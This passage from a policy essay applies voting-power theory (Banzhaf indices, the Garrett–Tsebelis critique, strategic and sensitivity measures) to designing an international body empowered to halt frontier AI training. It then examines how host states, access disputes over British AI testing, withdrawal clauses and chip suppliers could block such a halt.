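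A trigger body that voted only on findings would have the same difficulty, since each vote would be about restraint alone. Negotiators could avoid this by pairing restraint with benefits in the treaty, for example by giving access to other members' test results only to governments that accepted the halt procedure.

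## The dispute over whether power indices mislead designers

George Tsebelis thinks researchers should not use power indices to study the European Union at all, and he made the case with the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett in a series of articles between 1996 and 2001. In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1996) point out that the indices leave out what governments want, who makes proposals, and in what order the EU's institutions act. As a result, they argue, the indices overstate the influence of governments with extreme positions and understate that of centrist governments.

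Users of the indices had already admitted both omissions. In *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council*, Herne and Nurmi (1993) wrote that in a way the indices obviously don't measure voting power adequately, because they overlook control of the agenda and how likely particular coalitions are to form. They still used the indices to describe the rules. The dispute is about whether such a description helps someone design an institution.

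### Coalitions that skip a member

Garrett and Tsebelis imagine seven governments with one vote each, numbered from the least to the most favourable to European integration. A proposal needs five votes, and there are 21 ways to pick five governments. But governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would never form a coalition without 5, because any change that both 4 and 6 prefer to the status quo also suits 5. Only three of the 21 coalitions have no gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6, and 3 to 7.

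Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three of these coalitions, while 1 and 7 each belong to only one. Counting memberships gives each of the middle three 20% of the power and each of the outer two 6.7%. The Banzhaf index gives all seven governments 14.3% each.

An extreme member can even lose all its influence. In the invented five-member trigger body, the United States has 4 votes, China 3, the EU 2, and the UK and India 1 each, and a finding needs 6. If the UK is the most willing to halt training, followed by the EU, India, China and the United States, support for a finding builds in that order.

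| Least willing supporter | Votes with the UK | Votes without the UK | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3 | 2 | Fails either way |
| India | 4 | 3 | Fails either way |
| China | 7 | 6 | Passes either way |
| United States | 11 | 10 | Passes either way |

The UK's vote is decisive in two coalitions, which give it 7.7% of the power on paper. One leaves out the EU and China, and the other leaves out India. Both skip a member on the line, so neither can form if governments vote by their position on it. In a vote to end a halt, support would build from the American end, and the UK's vote would make no difference there either.

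This result is fragile. If China became slightly more willing than India to halt, then the UK, the EU and China would together have exactly 6 votes, and the UK could defeat a finding by leaving. With the UK still at the end of the line, its vote can matter in eight of the 24 possible orders of the other four.

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) also object to how Garrett and Tsebelis choose their coalitions. If each government votes for whichever of two outcomes is closer to what it wants, the no side can't have gaps either. That rules out the coalition of governments 2 to 6, because governments 1 and 7, at opposite ends of the line, would both have to vote no. With only two coalitions left, each extreme government's share of power rises from 6.7% to 10%. Each of the middle three still has twice that share, so the correction weakens the argument but doesn't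 overturn it.

### Judging a rule without knowing who wants what

Britain and Germany each had ten votes in the EU Council in the mid-1990s, so the indices gave them equal power. Garrett and Tsebelis thought this absurd because Britain's attachment to national sovereignty had kept it isolated since it joined. They also expected the new members, Austria, Finland and Sweden, to side with Germany more often than with Britain.

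Felsenthal and Machover reply that a constitution should not depend on which governments happen to agree when it is written. Elections change governments, and two countries such as Britain and Spain might be far apart on fishing but close on another issue. They therefore defend judging a voting rule from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. *Why Power Indices for Assessing European Union Decision-Making?* (Holler and Widgrén, 1999) makes a similar argument by comparing constitutions to contracts. It argues that the indices suit incomplete contracts, which leave future cases open, while models with fixed preferences treat the contract as complete.

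In the same 1999 exchange, Jan-Erik Lane and Sven Berg also appealed to the veil of ignorance, and tried to show that the bargaining assumptions of cooperative game theory fit the EU. Felsenthal and Machover agree with them that the indices are worth keeping, but find the second argument unconvincing and unnecessary, since the Banzhaf index does not depend on bargaining.

Garrett and Tsebelis answered in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999) that treating all possibilities as equally likely makes the results depend on how the possibilities are divided. For example, in a 15-member body with a ten-vote quota, a finding passes 15.1% of the time if each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. It passes 0.9% of the time if each is equally likely to vote yes, abstain or vote no, although an abstention has the same effect as a no under this rule. This is a serious objection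 to using the power to act as a forecast, but it does not affect the list of blocking coalitions, which requires no probabilities.

Garrett and Tsebelis's *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999) contains another argument that fails. They asked why four Mediterranean governments would ever vote as a bloc, when an index study put their combined power at about 0.32 if they voted separately and 0.247 if they voted together. Felsenthal and Machover point out that these figures are normalised, so they show shares of total power. On the absolute index, the bloc would have 0.355, while the four governments' separate figures would add up to only 0.325. That sum has no clear meaning anyway, because several members can be decisive in the same vote.

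How often governments change partners is partly a question of fact. Garrett and Tsebelis concede that one could defend the indices as the best feasible approximation if governments' positions were random across issues, but they think Europe's divisions are too stable for that. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the ordinary Banzhaf index for the EU Council with three versions that use empirical information. Their averages converged towards the ordinary index, which suggests that no single ordering of the member states dominates.

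That is good evidence for the indices in a council that deals with subjects as different as fishing and banking. A trigger body, however, would vote repeatedly on one kind of question. Its members could keep much the same order from vote to vote, as Garrett and Tsebelis assume, although the order might change with the nationality of the company under review.

### Who writes the proposal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws but has no vote in the Council. Suppose the seven governments want policies at 1 to 7 on a scale of integration, the status quo is at 1, and the Commission wants more integration than any of them. If the Council needed unanimity, government 1 would block every change. If it needs five votes, the Commission has to win over government 3, which prefers anything between 1 and 5 to the status quo. The Commission therefore proposes a policy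 just under 5, and governments 3 to 7 vote for it.

Under the procedure that Garrett and Tsebelis describe, the Council needs five of its seven votes to accept the Commission's proposal but all seven to amend it. The Commission therefore gets a policy that four of the seven governments consider too strict or would not have chosen themselves, even though an index of power in the Council gives the governments equal shares and the Commission none.

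Garrett and Tsebelis cite the exhaust standards for small cars as a real case. In 1989 the European Parliament wanted stricter standards than most governments did, and threatened to reject the whole law unless the Commission adopted its amendments, which the Commission did. The Council could then accept the stricter text by qualified majority, amend it unanimously, or let the law fail. It could not amend the text because at least three governments agreed with the Parliament, and letting the law fail would have thrown the car industry into confusion, so a reluctant majority accepted the stricter text.

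Felsenthal and Machover reply that the division of power inside the Council is worth knowing in its own right, and that several voting games can be combined into one large game covering all the institutions. The larger game can show which institutions have to agree, but it still takes the proposal as given, and the Commission's advantage lay in choosing the proposal. Garrett and Tsebelis wrote in *Even More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (2001) that making a proposal "has nothing to do with the probabilities calculated in power indices", and they called for a moratorium on index studies. Ignorance of the future is a weaker excuse for leaving out proposal rights than for leaving out preferences, because the treaty usually specifies who may propose what.

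Researchers never adopted the moratorium, and Kovács and colleagues were still using both main indices to study EU enlargement in 2025. They cite a 2011 comparison by Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén in support. Napel and Widgrén found that the standard indices give results quite close to those of a measure that includes strategy, provided that the Commission's preferences are drawn from the same distribution as the governments'. Garrett and Tsebelis instead assume that the Commission wants more integration than any government.

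In a trigger body, the proposer might be the head of the technical staff, whose job is to look for danger and who would probably be more willing than most governments to halt training. The indices would then be a poor guide to who shapes the outcome under a treaty with graded responses, though an automatic full halt would leave the proposer no response to choose.

### Measures that combine rules and preferences

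Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt tried to meet both objections in 1999 with a strategic power index. They model the whole procedure, let every participant act strategically, and calculate how far the outcome falls from each member's ideal point on average over many possible sets of preferences. If $\Delta_i$ is this average distance for member $i$, and $\Delta_d$ is the distance for an imaginary member with no vote, the index is

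$$\Psi_i = \frac{\Delta_d - \Delta_i}{\Delta_d}.$$

A member scores zero if the outcomes suit it no better than they suit the imaginary member. Felsenthal and Machover proved that if the possible outcomes are arranged symmetrically and all positions and proposals are independent and random, the index equals the absolute Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant. With only two possible outcomes, the constant is 1 and the indices are identical. Felsenthal and Machover took this as support for the Banzhaf index.

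But a member can get what it wants without having power. *Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) returns to the example of Luxembourg, whose vote could never change a result in the first Council of Ministers. The strategic index would still have shown Luxembourg as powerful, because its views were very similar to those of Belgium and the Netherlands. The index can even be negative for a member whose wishes are always the opposite of everyone else's. Napel and Widgrén also object that Felsenthal and Machover's proof replaces strategically chosen proposals with random ones, which removes what was new in the index.

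Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, instead propose measuring a member's power by how much the outcome would change if that member acted differently or wanted something different. When three members decide by majority on a single scale, for example, the outcome is the middle member's ideal point. If that point shifts slightly, the outcome shifts by the same amount, so the middle member's power is 1. A slight shift in either of the other members' ideal points changes nothing, so their power is 0. To measure power before preferences are known, one averages over the possible preferences. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are special cases of this approach, with particular assumptions about how likely each combination of votes is.

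The method distinguishes between two veto members that the indices treat as equals. In the earlier example, with responses from 0 (no action) to 10 (a full halt), one power wanted 3 and the other 2, and a proposer who wanted 9 could get just under 4. If the power at 2 moved to 2.1, the proposer could get just under 4.2. The outcome moves twice as far as that power does, so the power's sensitivity is 2. The power at 3 has a sensitivity of 0 because it would accept either outcome.

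Now suppose that nobody knows the two governments' positions, and that each position is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. Each government is then the more reluctant of the two half the time, and both have an average sensitivity of 1, which makes them equals again. So the same measure can describe the two governments as they are today or as a treaty has to treat them over decades.

This approach still requires someone to choose which change in preferences to consider. If the proposer wanted 3 instead of 9, a slight shift in the preference of the power at 2 would not change the outcome, but a shift from 2 to 1 would lower it from 3 to just under 2. The averages are also only as reliable as the assumed range of preferences, and a body that has never voted provides no data on that range.

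Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued in 2005 that a preference-based power index is impossible in principle. They reasoned that power is an ability, which people have whether or not they want to use it, so it must come from the rules and not from anyone's wishes. Napel and Widgrén defended the possibility of such an index later that year. Their sensitivity method suggests one answer, that what a government can bring about depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they want. Braham and Holler are surely right about a veto, which the United States would hold even if it supported every halt. But a small country whose vote counts only when China votes yes has no influence over a finding that China is certain to oppose, and it would be odd to call that luck.

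### The evidence from elections

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), the statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleagues Katz and Bafumi used election data to challenge the coin-toss assumption. The assumption implies that large electorates produce much closer results than small ones, in percentage terms, because chance differences even out. They tested this on American presidential elections by state from 1960 to 2000, on elections to both houses of Congress and to state legislatures, and on European national elections from 1950 to 1998.

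They fitted a curve in which the winning margin is proportional to $n^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. If voters decided by coin toss, $\alpha$ would be −0.5, and a value of 0 would mean that the size of the electorate doesn't affect the margin. The best fit for the presidential elections was −0.16, and in every other set of elections the value was also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

The reason is that voters' opinions shift together. A recession or a scandal changes opinion across a whole state or country, so California, which had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, did not behave like 38 independent Vermonts. To check this explanation, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled the congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The best fit became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if votes were coin tosses.

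Penrose's square-root rule gives a country with four times the population of another twice as many votes. Gelman and colleagues undermine this rule by estimating that a citizen's chance of deciding a national election falls almost in proportion to the number of voters. On that estimate, the larger country should have about three and a half times as many votes, and they regard simple proportionality as close enough.

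The economist Dennis Leech defended the coin-toss model in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (2003). In a passage that Gelman and colleagues quote, he derives the model from each voter's right to choose freely, which he thinks justifies counting every possible outcome once. They reply that treating all voters equally does not mean treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, since a model in which neighbours tend to vote alike can be just as fair to each voter. Their reply seems right, and it applies to governments as well as to citizens.

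The Banzhaf index of a trigger body depends on how governments vote in a council, though, and Gelman and colleagues' data do not test this. They studied how citizens choose their government, which is what the square-root rule depends on. Kaniovski and Das (2014) provide better evidence in *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation*. They simulated all possible voting games with up to six members and found that both main indices tended to overestimate members' power when votes were positively correlated. Votes in a trigger body would probably be positively correlated, because the governments would be reading the same test results.

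*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that supported the indices. Participants traded votes in supervised online chat rooms, which the researchers had set up to keep out other political forces as far as possible. Two standard indices matched the power that blocks of votes gave their holders, while the blocks' shares of the votes did not. An index can therefore work well where there are no allies or ideologies, though Garrett and Tsebelis would say that the EU has plenty of both.

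### Two known members and thirteen unknown ones

The negotiators of a trigger body would fit awkwardly between the two camps. They would know a lot about the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, but little about which other governments will hold seats in ten years or what AI systems will be able to do by then.

Suppose a council of 15 members needs ten votes for a finding. The table assumes throughout that the other 13 members vote as if by coin toss, and it varies only what the negotiators assume about the United States and China.

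| American and Chinese votes | Chance of a finding, no vetoes | Another member's chance of being decisive, no vetoes | Chance of a finding, both have vetoes | Another member's chance of being decisive, both have vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 15.1% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| One yes, one no | 13.3% | 12.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Both yes | 29.1% | 19.3% | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| Both no | 4.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |

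If the United States and China have no vetoes, knowing that they will vote on opposite sides hardly changes the other members' power, because the two votes cancel out. The index is then a fair guide even though it ignores their known disagreement. If both countries have vetoes, no finding can pass when they disagree, and the other members' 4.8% is an average that includes cases in which the two countries agree. Garrett and Tsebelis's complaint that power indices ignore preferences is therefore most damaging for the designs that the United States and China are most likely to demand.

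The first row still matters to the other members. A treaty might last for decades, and its two most powerful signatories could come to agree about the danger. A government deciding whether a seat is worth having would want to know what it gets in all four rows, and it cannot reliably estimate how likely each one is.

| Design question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which groups of members can block a finding? | List the winning coalitions, with no assumption about preferences |
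| Does an extra vote give a member any extra power? | Count swings |
| Is the rule fair to members who join later? | Use an a priori index, and check whether correlated votes change the answer |
| What response would the United States and China accept now? | Compare their positions with the status quo |
| How much can the technical head gain by drafting the proposal? | Model the procedure, then measure how sensitive the outcome is to the head's wishes |
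| How many votes should a large population bring? | Use election data, since coin tosses give the wrong answer |

Founders would also have to decide whether a finding should be easier to pass than other decisions, and a power index is little help with that. Koenig and Braeuninger (1997) raised the same difficulty about the EU, where governments let laws pass by majority in some policy areas and insist on unanimity in others. Figures for each member's relative power cannot explain that choice, which depends on whether the founders fear being outvoted more than being unable to act in each area.

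## Blocking a finding without a vote

Stopping a training run takes more than eight yes votes in a council of 15. Evaluators need access to the model so they can test it before members can vote sensibly, and after the vote someone has to make the developer stop. In a council without vetoes, the United States could lose the vote on an American model and still prevent the halt, because it controls the developer and most of the evidence.

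### Four stages between a model and a halt

The host state in the table is the country with legal authority over the developer. If a company trains its model in a data centre abroad, two countries may have to cooperate.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the host state can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators receive the model or the developer's test results | Forbid sharing, delay it, or classify the results |
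| Assessment | Evaluators judge what the model can do | Refuse repeat tests, or keep the developer's staff from answering questions |
| Vote | Enough council members support the finding | Vote no, with a veto or enough allies |
| Enforcement | The developer stops training | Do nothing |

A halt needs all four stages, so a state whose cooperation is necessary at any one of them can block it. If $W$ is the set of coalitions that can win the vote, and $R$ is the set of members whose cooperation the other stages need, the coalitions that can bring about a halt are

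$$W_R = \{\, S \in W : R \subseteq S \,\}.$$

Every member of $R$ is a veto member of this larger game, even if the treaty gives nobody a veto.

In a 15-member council with a simple majority, each member nominally has one fifteenth of the Banzhaf power, or 6.7%. If a halt also needs American cooperation, it takes the United States and at least seven of the other 14 members, which can happen in 9,908 ways. All of these are swings for the United States. Any other member has a swing only when the United States and exactly six of the remaining 13 are in favour, which can happen in $\binom{13}{6} = 1{,}716$ ways. The American share is therefore

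$$\frac{9{,}908}{9{,}908 + 14 \times 1{,}716} = 29.2\%.$$

In the last column of the next table, each member is again assumed to have an 80% chance of supporting a finding after a real crossing, and any government that votes yes is assumed to cooperate as well.

| Cooperation needed outside the vote | Banzhaf, United States | Banzhaf, China | Banzhaf, each other member | American power to prevent | Chance that a real crossing brings no halt |
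|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.21 | 0.4% |
| United States | 29.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.00 | 20.2% |
| United States and China | 26.5% | 26.5% | 3.6% | 1.00 | 36.1% |

The American share falls from 29.2% to 26.5% when Chinese cooperation is also necessary, but the United States can still block every halt. The first figure applies to stopping one American company, which takes American cooperation, and the second to stopping frontier training everywhere, which takes cooperation from both countries.

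If the United States refused to cooperate regardless of the test results, the other 14 members would still pass a correct finding 98.8% of the time, but American training would continue. A government could even vote yes and then fail to enforce the result, and its obstruction would not appear in the voting record.

The host state can also block a finding by withholding evidence, which changes how the other members vote. Without test results, members can't tell a model that has crossed the threshold from one that hasn't. Suppose each member then votes yes 40% of the time in either case. After a real crossing, the finding would pass 21% of the time at a quota of 8, instead of 99.6%, and 3.4% of the time at a quota of 10, instead of 94%. It would fail because governments that might have supported it don't vote for it, so the host state wouldn't have to defend a veto.

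### Britain's access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many of the most capable models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel companies to share them. The American government showed twice in 2026 how much depends on its own consent.

In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply, and a minister said that AISI had access to both models before their release. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic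 AI ban*. The administration restored access after weeks of negotiation.

The September dispute was about testing itself. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cites a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

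A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. In public, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with Washington and both companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

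On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. He spoke of working with the US government to "retain" access, and credited a recent summit with King Charles for the breakthrough. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

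Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations.

AISI has since tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model solved the institute's most advanced cyber test, which the testers had planned to use for several months, in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about \$50. The testers published the result about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. A trigger body would therefore need repeated access so that its evaluators could return with harder tests, and they would need to report before the developer had moved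 on.

In the September episode, Anthropic appears to have followed a request, without a vote or, as far as anyone has reported, a legal order. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A committee of British MPs wants a law with powers to demand access to models and to pause high-risk training, as reported in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a law would help with companies that train or sell models in Britain, but it would have had little power over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.

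The US government has more evidence than anyone else. All five major American developers give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House has also added a classified cybersecurity review, described in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a trigger body, the American delegate might know test results that the other 14 delegates had not seen.

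A treaty could ensure that a host state can't block a finding by refusing access to evaluators. If the state refused access for more than, say, 14 days, the body would presume that the model had crossed the threshold unless members voted otherwise. The state could still decline to enforce the finding.

The White House could probably impose a halt on American developers quickly if it wanted one, and no other member of a council could do so in its place. Besides issuing the June order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June order as a direct expression of the "grip" that the United States can exert on any AI laboratory. These measures restricted who could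 use finished models, however, and stopping a training run would cost a company more.

### Vetoes that are expensive to use

A veto can also have less effect than the voting rules suggest. Since April 2022 the UN General Assembly has met within ten working days of every Security Council veto to debate it. The debate draws publicity but carries no penalty, and this procedure did not stop Russia in March 2024 from vetoing the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. Monitoring thus continued without a UN mandate, much as the search for those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria continued after the OPCW took it over. However, the new team has no authority from the Council, so other states have less reason to answer its questions.

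Britain and France cast no vetoes in the thirty years after 1989, perhaps because a veto would have embarrassed them, or because the United States so often blocked what they disliked. The other three permanent members kept using theirs, which suggests that political embarrassment deters a veto mainly when little is at stake. A government that expected a halt to destroy its lead in AI would probably accept the embarrassment.

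Powerful countries also influence votes they do not hold. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it took an elected seat on the Security Council, and by more in years when the Council had important business. Each elected seat carries under 2% of the Banzhaf power, yet its holder's vote is evidently worth paying for. Powerful countries could influence votes in a trigger body the same way, by offering access to chips instead of aid.

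The board of the International Monetary Fund seldom takes formal votes. Randall Stone argued in 2011 that the United States uses informal contacts with the staff to get favourable treatment for countries it cares about. On his account, other members tolerate this because they want the United States to stay involved and because it intervenes only when its interests are strong. An index based on the American vote share measures neither this influence nor the restraint that makes it acceptable to other members.

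Overusing control over access to AI models can push other countries to seek alternatives. After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against depending on a few models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Union had launched a plan earlier that month to rely less on foreign technology. If such plans succeed, the United States will have less control over access in future disputes.

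### Leaving the agreement

A government that loses a vote can leave the treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both let a member withdraw with about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the member judges this for itself, a similar clause in an AI treaty would in effect let a government veto a halt on its own territory, if it accepted the consequences of leaving.

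Let $h$ be the loss a halt would cause a government, $v$ the political damage from using a veto, and $e$ the loss from leaving. A government with a veto blocks the halt if $h$ is greater than the smaller of $v$ and $e$. A government without one blocks it only if $h$ is greater than $e$. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that $v$ is 2 and $e$ is 8.

| Cost of the halt | With a formal veto | Without one |
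|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies |
| 5 | Vetoes | Complies |
| 10 | Vetoes and stays | Leaves |

Abolishing the veto produces a halt in the second case but loses a member in the third. A country that stays may accept the next finding, which strengthens the case for American and Chinese vetoes. Negotiators who refuse those vetoes have to ensure that a country would lose a lot by leaving.

What a member lost by leaving would depend mostly on what the other members did next. If the United States left, the remaining members would have at most 28% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, and China would have little reason to stay halted. That prospect would keep the American government in if it feared a race with China more than it disliked the halt, but not if it expected to win the race.

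Smaller countries could also undermine a halt, though more slowly. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before developers in another country caught up.

A long notice period would give the remaining members time to respond, but only if the departing government respects it. In January 2003, North Korea claimed that it could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on one day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993, before suspending that withdrawal.

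### Chip suppliers

Voting tables don't show how concentrated the supply chain for AI chips is. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory these chips need.

A supplier's power to block depends on whether customers can buy elsewhere. Suppose a country defies a finding and the council calls for an embargo. A sole supplier can enforce the embargo alone by refusing to sell, and no other country can undo that by selling a substitute. But if several suppliers make interchangeable parts, all of them have to refuse, so any one with enough capacity can defeat the embargo by continuing to sell.

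Even a perfect embargo would be slow, because the defiant country would keep the chips it already has. Chip suppliers can therefore weaken the country's next model far more easily than they can stop the one it is training now. If its stock of chips would otherwise have doubled in a year, the embargo would leave it with half as many as it would have had at the end of that year, but would not affect a training run already in progress.

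Countries with chip factories can block verification more directly, because Scher and colleagues' plan to track newly made chips through the supply chain requires their cooperation. Taiwan has such factories but is not a UN member, and China would almost certainly object to giving it a seat in a trigger body. If a halt needed eight of 15 votes plus Taiwan's cooperation, Taiwan would have 24.1% of the Banzhaf power in the resulting 16-player game, and each voting member would have 5.1%.

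That figure overstates Taiwan's freedom to refuse, because Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and support against China. American export rules also cover many foreign chips and machines that contain American technology. The United States therefore holds some of the leverage that appears to be Taiwanese or Dutch, and would have more ways to block a halt than the four-stage calculation includes.

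### Why the vote still matters

A voting rule that denies the United States and China vetoes may seem pointless if they can block a halt anyway. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls even minimal global AI governance a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies. This claim is hard to dispute for a halt to American training.

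The host government's consent is much less decisive for developers outside the United States and China. If a company in France or the United Arab Emirates crossed the threshold and its government refused to act, the United States and China could press that government by cutting off chips. Scher and colleagues also list sanctions and visa bans, and would even allow disrupting dangerous projects. The outcome would then depend on whether the council had the votes.

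A finding also helps the states that have to carry out sanctions. Interchangeable suppliers will give up sales more readily if they expect their competitors to do the same, and they can all learn from a public finding when to stop and on what grounds. Without one, each government has to judge the evidence alone and can cite doubts as an excuse not to act.

There is some evidence that formal approval changes opinion inside powerful countries. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found in 2004 that American presidents gained up to nine points more in public approval during military disputes when the Security Council supported them. A finding might similarly help a president who wanted to restrain American companies. It would put more pressure on a president who opposed the halt, but such pressure can achieve little against a determined government, as Assad's refusal to comply with the OPCW shows.

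The larger difference between a formal veto and a host state's refusal to enforce is what the other members can do afterwards. A veto prevents any official finding that the model is dangerous. If the host only declines to enforce, the finding stands, and the other 14 governments can bar the model from their markets, stop renting computing power to its developer and prepare their own networks for attack without the host's permission. A government that blocks access to the evidence can also deprive them of these options, without casting a vote.
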